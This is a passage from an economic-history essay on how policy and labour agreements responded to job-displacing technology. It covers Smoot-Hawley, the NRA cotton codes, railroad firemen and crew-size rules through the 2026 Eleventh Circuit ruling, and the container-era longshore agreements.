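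Total imports fell by 37% in value in the first year of the Smoot-Hawley Act. Mitchener and Pedemonte attribute about a quarter of that fall to the Act, and calculate that imports would have dropped by about 27% without it. Foreign sellers absorbed part of the duty for a couple of months, after which American buyers paid nearly all of it. The loss to the country was about 0.2% of a year's GDP, or as little as 0.02% if the tariff revenue is counted as a benefit.

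The loss was small partly because Americans already spent more than 95% of their money on domestic goods. This also limited how much a tariff could help idle factories. If an industry could make 100 units but sold only 75, and imports were 5% of the market, shutting out all imports would have let it sell about 4 more. A few industries faced far more foreign competition, but most already had nearly all of the home market.

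Exporters lost sales too. Using quarterly trade figures for 99 countries, Kris Mitchener, Kevin O'Rourke and Kirsten Wandschneider found in *The Smoot-Hawley Trade War* that American exports to countries that had protested against the tariff fell by 15 to 22%, and exports to those that retaliated fell by 28 to 33%. The most important American exports to the retaliating countries fell especially sharply. The tariff also reduced efficiency by keeping labour and capital in industries that used them less well. *Misallocation and Productivity Effects of the Smoot-Hawley Tariff* puts the additional loss of productivity between 1930 and 1933 at 0.5%.

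These losses are small beside those of the Depression. In 1933 output per adult was 39% below its trend, according to Cole and Ohanian's *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression* (2004). The tariff may have done more harm than the 0.2% suggests. Using a long run of American tariff changes, den Besten and Kanzig (2026) estimate in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Tariffs* that raising the average tariff rate by one percentage point eventually lowers GDP by about 0.9%, and manufacturing output by more. Their estimate includes temporary losses of production, which Mitchener and Pedemonte's calculation leaves out. But it is an average over many episodes, and the slump itself caused part of the rise in rates after 1930. Whichever figure is right, the tariff did not bring back factory jobs.

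### The thirty-hour bill

Senator Hugo Black of Alabama proposed a more direct remedy in December 1932, a bill to ban from interstate and foreign trade any goods made by people who worked more than five days a week or six hours a day. The AFL drafted the bill, and Black hoped it would create six million jobs, according to *Thirty-Hour Week*, a reference article. The Senate passed it on 6 April 1933 by 53 votes to 30.

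Fear of machines was only part of the motive for the thirty-hour bill. Some economists of the 1920s had recommended a shorter week to offset displacement, and in 1932 a movement called Technocracy made dramatic claims about machines destroying jobs. But Kidd, in *Black Thirty-Hour Bill*, writes that supporters saw the shorter week mainly as a temporary way to share work in the Depression. Frances Perkins, Franklin Roosevelt's Secretary of Labor, however, recalled in her oral history for Columbia University Libraries that she had taken the bill for one of many attempts to carry out the Technocrats' theories.

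Perkins's main objections were practical. The bill contained no minimum wage. A factory that employed 100 people for 48 hours a week at 50 cents an hour would need 160 people to get the same hours of work under the 30-hour limit. Each would earn $15 a week instead of $24, so the original workers' lost wages would fund the new jobs. If the factory kept weekly pay at $24, its hourly labour cost would rise by 60%, giving it a strong reason to buy machines. Perkins also complained that the limit made no allowance for differences between industries, saying in a speech that nobody had yet invented "a six hour cow".

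Roosevelt also thought the limit too rigid. His advisers, lobbied by trade associations and unions, prepared a broader law, the National Industrial Recovery Act, which he signed on 16 June 1933. Perkins persuaded Black to stop pressing his bill because the new Act would let each industry agree its own hours. Black later revived it, but in August 1935 the Senate rejected it by 61 votes to 23 as a substitute for another measure (Voteview, 1935). The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 did not include the thirty-hour limit.

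### The recovery codes and the cotton mills

The Recovery Act suspended the antitrust laws, which forbid competitors to fix prices, for any industry that adopted a "code of fair competition". Firms and workers negotiated the code under a new agency, the National Recovery Administration. The president approved it only if the industry raised wages and accepted collective bargaining. By 1934 the codes covered more than 500 industries and nearly 80% of private employment outside farming. Minimum prices were the most common restriction on competition, but Cole and Ohanian also list limits on production, the working week, and investment in plant and equipment.

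Cotton textiles had one of the first codes, and the mill owners proposed the limits themselves. In 1933 their trade association, the Cotton-Textile Institute, called for a 40-hour week for workers and an 80-hour week for machines. Time reported that the Institute's president, George Sloan, at first had the support of mills with only 10 million of the industry's 30 million spindles. He took a code to the White House before the Recovery Act had passed the Senate. According to Time, Roosevelt told him that 40 hours was "not good enough", but the 40-hour week stayed in the code. *Executive Order 6206-A* (Roosevelt, 1933) gave the code final approval on 16 July.

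The limits on workers' hours and on machine hours affected jobs differently. If a mill ran two shifts of 55 hours, a 40-hour week meant that other people could work the hours its workers gave up. But a mill that ran three shifts of 40 hours, with 100 people on each, had to close one shift under the 80-hour machine limit and dismiss 100 people. Other mills might take over its trade and hire some of them. The machine limit was therefore not a make-work rule. It held down the supply of cloth so that prices would rise, and it favoured mills that had never run at night over those that had.

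The cotton code limited how long mills could run their machines, but a mill could still buy more of them. The code therefore allowed the industry's committee to recommend that mills obtain a certificate before installing extra spindles or looms. Mills needed no certificate to replace old machines with the same number of new ones, so they could still exchange slow looms for faster ones that needed less labour. The rule restrained the industry's capacity much more than it restrained labour-saving technology.

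Even with the 80-hour limit, mills could produce more than they could sell. The National Recovery Administration's *Codes of Fair Competition* includes orders that temporarily cut machine hours further for mills making bed sheeting and fine goods. The agency also refused the industry's request in the autumn of 1933 for a further exemption covering tyre yarns and fabrics. The system ended on 27 May 1935, when the Supreme Court ruled that the Recovery Act had unconstitutionally delegated Congress's power to make laws. The mill limits lasted less than two years, during a slump when few owners needed more machinery, so any delay they caused was probably short.

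### What the codes did to output, prices and jobs

Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian, who made the best-known estimate of the damage, found that wages and prices rose in the industries the policies covered but not in the others. Real wages in manufacturing were about 3% above trend in 1933, 11% in 1934 and 24% in 1939. These increases are striking because employers can normally find workers willing to accept less during mass unemployment.

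Cole and Ohanian built a mathematical model to estimate how this affected the whole economy. In the model, firms in a covered industry could fix prices together only if they shared the gains with their workers. Workers already in the industry bargained for a high wage and influenced how many others could join them. They kept the group small because admitting more people would have reduced each worker's gain. Covered industries therefore produced less and hired fewer people than they would have under competition. Cole and Ohanian calculated that such policies accounted for about 60% of the gap between actual output and its trend. In their 2001 working paper, they concluded that price-fixing alone did much less harm than price-fixing tied to high wages.

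The 60% figure covers the years to 1939, so it does not measure the effect of the codes alone. Cole and Ohanian argue that the government continued the policy after 1935 by strengthening unions and neglecting the antitrust laws. Between June 1935 and May 1936, for example, the Interior Department received identical bids from steel firms on 257 occasions. The figure also depends on the model's estimate of how fast the economy would have recovered under competition, which nobody can observe. The comparison between covered and uncovered industries is firmer evidence, but it concerns wages and prices, not total output.

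Dimitri Papadimitriou and Greg Hannsgen, in *The New New Deal Fracas*, doubt that the Recovery Act and the union law of 1935 significantly prolonged the Depression. Rauchway, in *Field on the New Deal recovery*, reports that the economic historian Alexander Field calls Ohanian's argument "unpersuasive". Field credits the recovery agency with helping to stop the fall in prices, which other economists blame for deepening the slump. The economy grew strongly in the spring of 1933 and faltered in late summer and autumn, soon after the first codes. This timing does not settle whether the codes were to blame, because Andrew Jalil and Gisela Rua, in the same volume as Beaudreau's article, attribute the setback partly to mixed messages from the government that made people doubt prices would keep rising.

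Cole and Ohanian also point out, in a passage quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Cole and Ohanian ask a good question about the Great Depression* (2011), that hours worked per adult were about 27% below their 1929 level in 1933 and still 21% below it in 1939, so most of the recovery in output came from higher productivity. They reason that if weak demand had been the problem, its revival should have put people back to work. The same figures would have alarmed anyone who already feared machines, because output across the economy had recovered more than hours of work. According to Gregory Woirol's history of the debate, quoted by EconoSpeak (2014), many economists drawing on John Maynard Keynes had concluded by the end of the 1930s that nothing in a market economy guaranteed new work for people displaced by machines. The Second World War then brought full employment without any limit on machinery,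 and most economists stopped worrying about the question.

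## Train crews in the United States and Canada since 1937

The limits on cotton machinery lasted less than two years, but a railroad dispute that began in the same period went on for decades. A steam locomotive needed an engineer to drive and a fireman to feed the fire. Diesel locomotives, which came into road service in the early 1930s, burned their fuel inside the engine, so the fireman had no fire to feed.

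### How the fireman stayed aboard

The first diesels ran with only an engineer in the cab. Horowitz's *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads* reports that several early passenger trains covered long distances this way. The railroads argued that firemen had neither the training nor the experience to look after a diesel engine. In 1935 the firemen's union, the Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen, threatened to strike against the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy Railroad, and the company agreed to put a fireman on its streamlined diesel passenger trains. Many other railroads soon signed similar agreements. By late 1936 railroads were also using diesels to haul freight and move cars around their yards, and the union asked for a fireman on every diesel.

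The National Diesel Agreement of February 1937 gave the union most of what it wanted. Nearly all American railroads promised to carry a fireman, or "helper", on diesels that pulled main-line passenger trains, and on any other diesel with more than 90,000 pounds of weight on its driving wheels. Most diesels already exceeded that threshold.

The concession was cheap at the time. One estimate put the extra payroll at about $445,000 a year for the whole industry, and the union expected about 700 more jobs. Emergency Board No. 154 (1963), which President John F. Kennedy appointed to investigate a later stage of the dispute, did not know what the railroads had received in return, if anything. They may have thought it a low price for avoiding a strike. But the agreement covered future diesels as well as existing ones, so its cost grew as railroads replaced their steam engines with diesels.

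Some states also set the size of train crews by statute. These full-crew laws applied regardless of what a railroad and its unions had agreed, and in 1970 they still required some railroads to fill firemen's jobs.

None of this stopped railroads from switching to diesels, though the agreement delayed the cut in staff. In *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Akron & Barberton Belt Railroad Company* (1967), the D.C. Circuit described the outcome as "almost one hundred percent diesel operation". Because a steam engine also needed a fireman, the agreement removed one of the diesel's savings without making it more expensive to staff than the engine it replaced. If a steam engine cost $200 a day to run and a diesel $140, each including $20 for a fireman, a railroad saved $60 a day by switching and would have saved $80 without the fireman. The agreement could prevent a purchase only where a diesel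 was cheaper than steam without a fireman but not with one.

In 1943 and 1948 the firemen's union asked for a second fireman on some diesels, partly to deal with fires and explosions in the engine room. Government boards refused both times. The 1948 board noted that such accidents were rare and that another fireman could have done little to prevent most of them.

### Canada's royal commission

In early 1956, Canadian Pacific Railway proposed to stop using firemen on freight and yard diesels. The union rejected a conciliation board's findings and struck briefly in January 1957. The strike ended when both sides agreed to a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, led by R. L. Kellock.

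A Canadian freight train then usually had a crew of five. The engineer, the fireman and one trainman rode in the locomotive, and the conductor and another trainman rode in the caboose, a car at the back of the train. Horowitz sets out the union's four arguments for the fireman and the commission's answer to each.

The union first argued that the fireman was needed to pass on hand signals from the left side of the cab. The commission replied that ground crews could signal directly to the engineer. In the few places where the view was blocked, the railway could use locomotives with controls on both sides. The union conceded that this was physically possible.

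Its second argument was that the fireman watched for people and vehicles on the track. The trainman already sat on the same side of the cab and had the same duty. Two men did the job on passenger trains, and nobody claimed they did it badly.

The union's third claim was that the fireman helped with mechanical trouble. By then the company let only the engineer make repairs on the road, and only minor ones, and it gave engine crews no tools for them. An engineer working without a fireman might sometimes have to stop the train to reset an alarm, but the commission thought this too rare to matter. This part of the case against the firemen was the weakest, because the company had narrowed their duties in a bulletin issued in October 1956, when the dispute was already under way.

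Finally, the union said that the fireman could take over if the engineer fell ill. The commission answered that the trainman could stop the train with an emergency valve, and that some locomotives had a "dead-man" control, which stops the engine when the engineer lets go.

The commission also pointed to railways that already ran without firemen, including a 357-mile line to the iron mines at Knob Lake. It concluded that freight and yard diesels did not need firemen. Much of this reasoning, however, depended on someone besides the engineer being in the cab of a freight train. The commission decided that a third man was unnecessary but did not consider whether an engineer could work alone on a long freight run.

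The decision affected about 2,475 firemen. Canadian Pacific expected to save $5.7 million in the first year and $11.6 million a year once all its locomotives were diesel. The commission adopted the company's plan, which treated each fireman according to whether he could reasonably have thought his job permanent when he took it. Men hired at least three years before the company announced its intention in April 1956 received full protection. They kept their rights, but the company would not replace them when they left.

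The union refused the plan and struck in May 1958. The other railway unions gave it too little support, trains ran without firemen, and the strike collapsed after three days. Canadian National Railway obtained much the same settlement in 1959.

### The American dispute and Award 282

American railroads had also asked in 1956 for the right to decide when to use firemen, but they withdrew the proposal in exchange for a three-year wage agreement. When that expired in 1959, they proposed much broader changes to the rules on crew sizes, job assignments and pay for all five unions whose members ran the trains, including the firemen's. They charged that featherbedding cost them more than $500 million a year.

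This breadth probably helped the American firemen. The firemen had fought alone in Canada, but in the United States the other unions also had rules to defend. According to Emergency Board No. 154, a joint strike or lockout would have stopped traffic on 92% of US railroad mileage, and governments badly wanted to avoid one.

A commission appointed by President Dwight Eisenhower reported in 1962, after more than a year of study, that most freight and yard diesels did not need firemen. The railroads broadly accepted its findings, but the unions did not. In March 1963 the Supreme Court ruled that the parties had used up every procedure in the Railway Labor Act, the law that governs bargaining on the railroads, which left the unions free to strike and the railroads free to impose new rules. The unions then turned down President John F. Kennedy's proposal that Supreme Court Justice Arthur Goldberg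 arbitrate the dispute.

On 28 August 1963, Congress passed a law that forbade a strike and sent the two main issues, firemen and crew size, to a board of seven arbitrators. The railroads and the unions each chose two members, and the president chose three neutral ones. Emergency Board No. 177 (1970), which a later president appointed when the dispute resumed, called this the first law to impose arbitration to prevent a national rail strike.

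In Award 282, issued that November, the arbitrators allowed the railroads to eliminate 90% of firemen's positions in freight and yard service. The union could choose which 10% to keep, on grounds of safety or excessive workload. Each fireman's treatment depended on his length of service, as it had in Canada.

| Group | Canadian Pacific settlement, 1958 | Award 282, 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest-serving firemen | Hired before April 1953: kept their rights as firemen, but the company did not fill their jobs after them | More than ten years: a job until retirement or resignation |
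| Middle group | Hired from April 1953 to March 1956: other train or yard work where available, with pay protection at those rates | Two to ten years: a comparable job |
| Newest firemen | Hired from April 1956: preference over outside applicants, but no right to a job | Under two years: severance pay, in some cases six months' wages |

The American terms were more generous to the newest men. The lifetime guarantees resembled the buyouts that Pacific coast dock employers were offering at the time.

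By the time of the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the railroads had removed 18,000 firemen, paid about $36 million in severance and found comparable jobs for 1,200. The number of firemen then fell more slowly. About 20,000 still worked on American locomotives in 1970, partly because of the guarantees and partly because the award did not cover passenger trains.

The railroads told the 1970 board that eliminating the 18,000 jobs had saved them more than $1 billion in six years. They said restoring the jobs would add $233 million a year to their costs, or about $13,000 a job. These figures come from one side of a labour dispute, and they measure the cost to employers, which is larger than the loss to the whole economy.

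### Why the award did not end the dispute

Congress had limited the award to two years. The unions assumed that the old rules would return when it expired in 1966, and the firemen's union had already given notice that it wanted many of the jobs back. The D.C. Circuit held instead that under the Railway Labor Act, existing work rules, including those set by the award, stay in force until someone changes them through the Act's procedures. The judges added that a return to the old rules would have wiped out the lifetime guarantees. The same principle had earlier helped the firemen by keeping the 1937 agreement in force while the railroads tried to end it.

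In July 1970 the United Transportation Union, formed when the firemen's union merged with three others, struck against three railroads, and the other railroads threatened to lock out their workers. Because the union represented both firemen and brakemen, it could now agree to combine the two jobs.

Emergency Board No. 177 based its recommendations on a tentative agreement under which the railroads would hire no more firemen, existing firemen would keep their protection, and the job would disappear by attrition. The union would also promise not to oppose the repeal of state full-crew laws. Canadian Pacific had obtained similar terms in 1958, two years after proposing them. American railroads had also made their first proposal in 1956, but they were still bargaining in 1970.

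### Whether the firemen did useful work

The 1963 arbitrators found that firemen performed useful services, and they called the charge that firemen were paid for nothing "frequently and irresponsibly made". But they also found that the trainman in the cab usually made a fireman unnecessary on freight trains, and that neither freight nor yard diesels needed a rule requiring a fireman on every locomotive.

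The railroads and the unions disagreed less about firemen than their slogans suggested. Emergency Board No. 154 reported that the railroads accepted most of the firemen's tasks as necessary, including keeping the left-hand lookout, relaying signals and detecting faults. They argued only that other crew members could do them. The unions implied that a significant number of jobs could be cut, for example on yard engines that worked in daylight.

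By 1970 the railroads had been running with fewer firemen for several years. The union offered statistical evidence that accident rates had risen as the firemen left, and medical testimony about the strain on engineers who worked without a fireman. The railroads replied that the changes in the accident figures had little or nothing to do with firemen. The board sided with the railroads, but its short report neither reproduces the statistics nor explains what was wrong with them. The board's stronger argument was that the neutral members of every earlier board had reached the same conclusion.

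The union also made an argument about training that the railroads found harder to dismiss. Firemen had traditionally gone on to become engineers, so a railroad that stopped hiring firemen also stopped training future engineers. The union presented figures on a shortage of engineers, and the board recommended a training programme to fill the gap. The 1963 board had foreseen this problem. The railroads therefore had to spend some of what they saved on firemen's wages on training that the old system had provided as a by-product.

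### Radios and other investment

Even if employing firemen did not delay the diesel, it may have delayed smaller improvements. Canadian Pacific told the Kellock commission that it would install radios between the locomotive and the back of the train on two western main lines if it could stop employing firemen. Radio could partly replace the workers who passed signals by hand. But the company made this offer while trying to win its case, and Horowitz does not report whether it kept its word.

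The evidence of delay is better in the United States, though the cause was a related rule. Local agreements gave some workers special payments for using portable radios. In 1970 the two sides had settled most of the firemen's dispute when the talks broke down over these radios. The railroads wanted radio use included in the settlement, while the union wanted to negotiate it separately. Emergency Board No. 177 thought the railroads had a good argument but did not want to lose a nearly complete agreement over it.

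*Input allocation efficiency in the United States railroad industry* (Al-Hadi, Bitzan and Peoples, 2019) provides a broader test. It uses the costs of the largest railroads from 1983 to 2015 to estimate "shadow" prices, the prices at which a railroad's actual mix of labour, fuel, equipment and other inputs would have been the cheapest. A railroad that must employ more people than it wants will behave as if labour were cheaper than it is. The study found that the balance between labour and each of the other inputs was more efficient in 2015 than in 1983, as unions accepted looser work rules.

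That is consistent with the old rules having distorted investment. But the study starts two decades after Award 282, and the government had also freed railroads from much economic regulation. It cannot show how much equipment railroads went without because of the firemen, and the evidence from the dispute doesn't give a figure either.

### What smaller crews saved

The average train crew fell from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, largely because railroads stopped running cabooses and removed the workers who rode in them. Bitzan and Keeler (2003), in *Productivity Growth and Some of Its Determinants*, estimated the value of this change.

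John Bitzan and Theodore Keeler fitted a translog cost function to data from 1983 to 1997 on Class I railroads, the largest freight companies. The function relates a company's total costs to the amount it carries, the prices it pays for labour and other inputs, and other features of its operations. Its form does not fix in advance how easily a railroad can replace one input with another. This method let them estimate the effect of removing cabooses separately from the effects of traffic, prices and other technical progress.

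One study found that removing cabooses and their crews had cut a typical railroad's costs by 5 to 8% in 1997, saving Class I railroads together $2 billion to $3.3 billion a year. It estimated that without the other advances made since 1983, costs in 1997 would have been 36 to 43% higher.

The caboose estimate is the best available measure of what crew rules could cost, because it covers the whole industry and comes from neither side of a dispute. However, it applies to brakemen and conductors at the back of the train, not firemen. Like the railroads' figures for the firemen, it measures employers' savings rather than the gain to the whole economy.

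If an earlier agreement on crews had brought such savings sooner, each year gained would have been valuable. But Bitzan and Keeler found that productivity growth did not slow between 1983 and 1997, and may have risen slightly. Railroads had many other ways to cut costs while they bargained over crews.

### The two-person rule of 2024

Most trains now have an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who manages the train, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. Some smaller railroads use only one person. The argument has therefore moved from whether trains need a third person in the cab to whether they need a second.

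In July 2013 a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the American safety regulator, proposed a minimum crew of two in 2016. It withdrew the proposal in 2019, saying that its accident data did not show one-person crews to be less safe and that a rule would hold back automation. It also tried to stop states from setting their own minimums. A federal appeals court threw out that decision in 2021, and the FRA proposed a new rule the following year. Before it issued the final rule, a train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023 and spilled toxic chemicals. Reuters connects the rule with the scrutiny that followed the derailment and with a campaign by organised labour.

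The rule, which took effect in June 2024, requires two crew members on most trains. Smaller railroads that had used one-person crews for at least two years may continue to do so, even with hazardous cargo. Smaller railroads may also start new one-person operations without hazardous cargo if they notify the FRA and adopt certain safety measures. The largest railroads, and any railroad that wants to begin carrying hazardous materials with one person, need permission to use one-person crews. They must submit a risk assessment for public comment and show that the operation would be "as safe or safer" than one with two people.

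Six railroads and two trade groups sued. On 11 August 2026, the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*.

The FRA gave several reasons for wanting a second person. Some freight trains are now nearly three miles long and harder to manage. The rate of accidents caused by human error rose by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022. The automatic braking system that railroads recently had to install still has outages and does not do everything a conductor does. A lone engineer may fall ill or asleep, and a second person can set hand brakes, help emergency services and clear a blocked road crossing. A former engineer described his conductor running out onto the nose of the locomotive to warn a child who had not responded to the horn.

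Judge Elizabeth Branch, in dissent, accepted none of this as evidence about crew size. She argued that the FRA had not shown that smaller crews caused the rise in human error, and that it had not identified one accident that a second person would have prevented. Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew had contributed to the Lac-Mégantic disaster. The FRA had also relied on a North Dakota collision between a train with a crew of two and one with a crew of three. A larger crew had helped after that accident but had not prevented it.

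The majority answered that serious accidents are rare, and that a regulator need not wait until there have been enough of them for statistical evidence. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but the ruling does not establish that two people are safer than one, because the judges asked only whether the FRA had acted reasonably and explained its decision. The FRA said it lacked the data to put a monetary value on the benefits.

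The cost is just as uncertain. The FRA estimated $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for applying for exceptions and complying with their terms. It counted no extra wages, because the largest railroads already run their main-line trains with at least two people. The railroads said the biggest cost was the savings they would lose by not moving to one-person crews. The majority called this speculative, since a railroad can apply for permission to use them. The dissent thought the FRA should have counted the lost savings, as it had in 2016.

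Branch has the stronger economic argument here, whatever the law requires. A rule that stops employers from cutting jobs in future has a cost even if it adds no jobs today, and the caboose estimate suggests that the cost could be large if many railroads would otherwise drop the conductor. It is not known how many would. In a small early test of the permission process, First Coast Railroad applied to run trains with one person, and the FRA invited comments until 14 May, according to PRIA's *One-Person Train Crews* (2026).

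The rule could discourage investment in equipment whose main attraction is letting one person, or nobody, run a train. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Full Crew Railroad Regulation* makes this argument, as the FRA did in 2019. The rule does not ban any machine, however, and a separate mandate required railroads to install automatic braking. Railroads fear that driverless trucks will undercut them on labour costs, though unions have sought laws to keep human drivers in trucks too.

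The railroads have tried to have the rule repealed as well as struck down. FreightWaves' *Railroads want feds to scrap 2-person train crew rule* reports that their trade association, the Association of American Railroads, asked the Trump administration to repeal it, calling it an obstacle to technological progress. The administration refused. David Fink, its nominee to run the FRA, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that he would keep the rule, according to Sneider (2025), *Fink says he'll uphold FRA's 2-person train crew rule*. Representative Eric Burlison introduced a bill to void the rule that September, but it made no further progress, according to Congress.wiki's *Train Crew Choice Act*.

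The administration's support for the crew rule did not extend to all railroad regulation. In May 2026, while government lawyers were defending the crew rule in court, the Federal Railroad Administration (2026) proposed to rescind another 2024 rule, on the certification of signal workers.

After the ruling, the trade associations said they were considering their options, and the National Taxpayers Union expected a request for a rehearing by the full court, according to FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA's two-person rail crew rule*. The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen (BLET) thanked President Trump for defending the rule and asked Congress to put a stronger version into law, so that a future administration could not withdraw it. The union wants the law to require a certified engineer and a certified conductor, so that a railroad could not comply by using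 any two employees.

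## Containers and automated cranes at the docks since 1960

While American railroads were still fighting over firemen, shipping employers on the Pacific coast paid longshoremen, the workers who load and unload ships (called dockers in Britain), to give up similar make-work rules. Much of the work those rules covered soon disappeared anyway with the arrival of the shipping container, a steel box that a crane can move between ship, truck and train without anyone touching the goods inside. Unions on the Atlantic coast and in Britain bargained for different terms when containers arrived. In 2024, a dispute over automated cranes led to a three-day strike on the East and Gulf Coasts.

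### Dock work before the container

Most general cargo once travelled as separate sacks, crates and barrels. Men on the dock piled the pieces on a board, a winch hoisted the load over the ship's hatch in a sling, and men in the hold stowed each piece by hand.

On the Pacific coast, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), led by Harry Bridges, had won detailed rules for this work. *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979) describes the most important ones. A sling load could weigh no more than 2,100 pounds, and eight men customarily worked in the hold at each hatch. Cargo that arrived on a pallet had to touch the dock before it reached the ship, and longshoremen might have to take it off the pallet and load it again.

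The sling limit protected the men in the hold, who had to lift whatever the winch brought them. The double handling was a make-work rule, much like the printers' resetting of advertisements.

Bridges and his colleagues decided in 1957 that they could not defend the rules indefinitely. High labour costs were already driving coastal cargo to trucks and railways, and the union's leaders feared that the government would step in if they refused to change. They offered to let employers "buy out the property rights" that longshoremen had acquired through the rules. In 1959 the employers set aside $1.5 million as a first payment.

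### The 1960 agreement

The union and the employers signed the full agreement on 18 October 1960. The terms are in the *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) of the Pacific Maritime Association, the employers' body. The union agreed that employers could change working methods, use labour-saving devices and stop hiring unnecessary men. The agreement also ended multiple handling. The minimum in the hold fell from eight men to four, though employers had to add two men to unload cargo by hand and four to load it. The old sling limit still applied only where working methods had not changed since it was set.

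If the union disagreed about how many men a new method needed, employers could also set the number themselves, and work continued while the dispute went through the grievance procedure. In return, employers promised not to impose a "speed up", which the agreement defined as an onerous workload on the individual worker, not higher output from machines or better organisation.

The employers promised $5 million a year for five and a half years. With the earlier $1.5 million, the fund came to $29 million. Part of it guaranteed longshoremen a minimum number of hours' pay each week if the new methods reduced their work, but not if a decline in trade did. The rest paid for other benefits, including early retirement. If the union stopped work in breach of the agreement, the employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day.

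Only men who were fully registered when the agreement was signed could draw on the fund, and their number fell as they left. The deal therefore combined a buyout with attrition, as the arbitrators' award to railroad firemen did three years later.

In 1966 the parties renewed the agreement for five years at $6.9 million a year and dropped the wage guarantee. A longshoreman aged 62 with 25 years' service could now retire with $13,000. He lost $83.33 for every month he stayed on after qualifying, up to $3,000 in total.

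### What happened to productivity, and who gained

Productivity in cargo handling is hard to measure because a ton of grain poured through a chute takes far less work than a ton of crates. The employers kept detailed productivity records from 1960 to 1963, then abandoned them as unreliable. Paul Hartman's *Collective Bargaining and Productivity* (1969), a study of the agreement, examines the sources of the productivity change separately from its effects on the workers and the industry. This separation matters because the new rules and machines arrived together. Garland Keesling's simpler series uses employers' data, counts a ton of dry bulk cargo as a fifth of a ton, and shows how the gains developed over a longer period.

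| Pacific coast | 1960 | 1966 | 1970 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tons handled per hour of work | 0.84 | 1.17 | 2.01 | 4.70 |
| Hours worked (millions) | 23.8 | 26.7 | 19.7 | 12.0 |
| Labour cost per hour | $4.13 | $5.89 | $6.94 | $15.53 |
| Labour cost per ton | $4.94 | $5.02 | $3.46 | $3.31 |

During the first agreement, output per hour rose by 40% and labour cost per hour by 43%, so the cost of handling a ton hardly changed. Without the gain in output, the same rise in hourly cost would have raised the cost per ton to about $7. Longshoremen worked more hours in 1966 than in 1960 because cargo had grown faster than output per hour, so the displacement that the fund was meant to cover had not yet reduced total hours.

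Between 1966 and 1977 output per hour quadrupled, and longshoremen's hours fell by more than half. Labour cost per ton fell by a third in dollars, and by considerably more after inflation. Keesling calculates that employers saved nearly $4.1 billion from 1960, compared with what handling the same cargo would have cost at 1960 productivity. That figure overstates the savings due to the agreement, because shippers would not have sent nearly three times as much cargo across docks that still handled it by hand, and employers would have introduced some machines without the agreement.

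FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history, estimates that the industry saved about $200 million under the first agreement alone. The same calculation with Keesling's figures gives roughly $130 million by mid-1966. Both sums are several times the $29 million fund, although neither deducts the price of the new equipment. Employers therefore seem to have made a good bargain, and registered longshoremen received higher pay and better pensions. Ships also spent less time in port, a benefit that labour costs do not include.

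Younger men did less well. Longshoremen with limited registration, known as B men, had no share in the fund and did much of the hard work in the hold. FoundSF's *B Men and Automation*, by a critic of Bridges, describes a speed-up there and reports that 42% of full union members voted against the 1966 renewal. According to Air Freight News, Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, rejected the charge that the employers had manipulated Bridges. By the mid-1960s the union itself was asking for more machines, which made sense for men who still lifted cargo by hand.

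The 1960 agreement had allowed employers to bring in machines without a strike, but it had not settled who would do the work that containers moved inland. In July 1971 the West Coast longshoremen began a 134-day strike. They wanted the work of packing containers and a guaranteed income, and the employers wanted to cap the cost of the guarantee. The settlement gave registered men 36 hours' pay a week, which employers financed partly with a charge of a dollar a ton on containers loaded or unloaded within fifty miles of a port.

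### The East Coast: guaranteed pay and the fifty-mile rule

Dockers from Maine to Texas belonged to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), whose negotiations were harder. The Labor Department sponsored a study of staffing on these docks in 1963 and 1964, but a long strike followed the next negotiations, according to a 1966 paper for the National Academy of Arbitrators. New York employers eventually got the standard gang cut from 20 men to 17. In exchange, they guaranteed regular longshoremen 1,600 hours' pay a year, and later a full year's pay.

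The guarantee gave idle men a reason to stay on the register, while the Pacific coast scheme of 1966 paid men to retire and paid them less if they waited. Neither arrangement preserved the old number of jobs. Capital & Main reports that longshore employment in New York and New Jersey fell from 35,000 in the 1950s to 3,500.

The ILA also won payments, called container royalties, for cargo that its members no longer packed. The three royalties date from 1960, 1971 and 1977, according to the *Master Contract*, the union's current agreement with USMX, the East and Gulf Coast employers' body. Each is generally a dollar a ton, so a carrier pays $60 in total for a container holding 20 tons that other workers packed. Two of the royalties supplement dockers' pay and the third helps fund their health care. The royalties transfer money from shipping companies and their customers to dockers without requiring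 unnecessary work.

Under the Rules on Containers, which began in 1969, members of the International Longshoremen's Association had to unpack and repack some containers at the pier. The rules applied to containers that consolidators, companies that combine small shipments from several customers, had packed at their own warehouses within fifty miles of a port. A carrier that skipped this work paid a penalty of $1,000. The D.C. Circuit (1982) recorded shippers' complaints of delay, higher labour costs, theft and damage from bad packing. The rules hurt small local shippers most, because a firm that could fill a container with its own goods could usually avoid them. The judges also accepted that the rules had prevented further losses of dockers' jobs.

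In 1985 the Supreme Court held that the rules were a lawful attempt to preserve dockers' traditional work. The Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates ocean shipping, nevertheless found that the rules discriminated unfairly among shippers. The D.C. Circuit upheld the commission in 1988, and the Justice Department's *International Longshoremen's Association, et al., Petitioners v. Federal Maritime Commission, et al* (1988) opposed the union's appeal to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear it. The rules attached to the current contract omit the fifty-mile requirement but still forbid carriers to move containers elsewhere to avoid using ILA labour.

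The 1982 opinion, as published by Justia, describes the rules as a compromise that let most containers through in return for some of the old work. The rules did not keep containers off the East Coast but, like bogus type, added a cost to the new method. Such costs could drive cargo to another port. The current contract lets a port charge lower tonnage assessments where that is essential to preserving its ILA workforce, which implies that both sides take this risk seriously.

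### Britain's National Dock Labour Scheme

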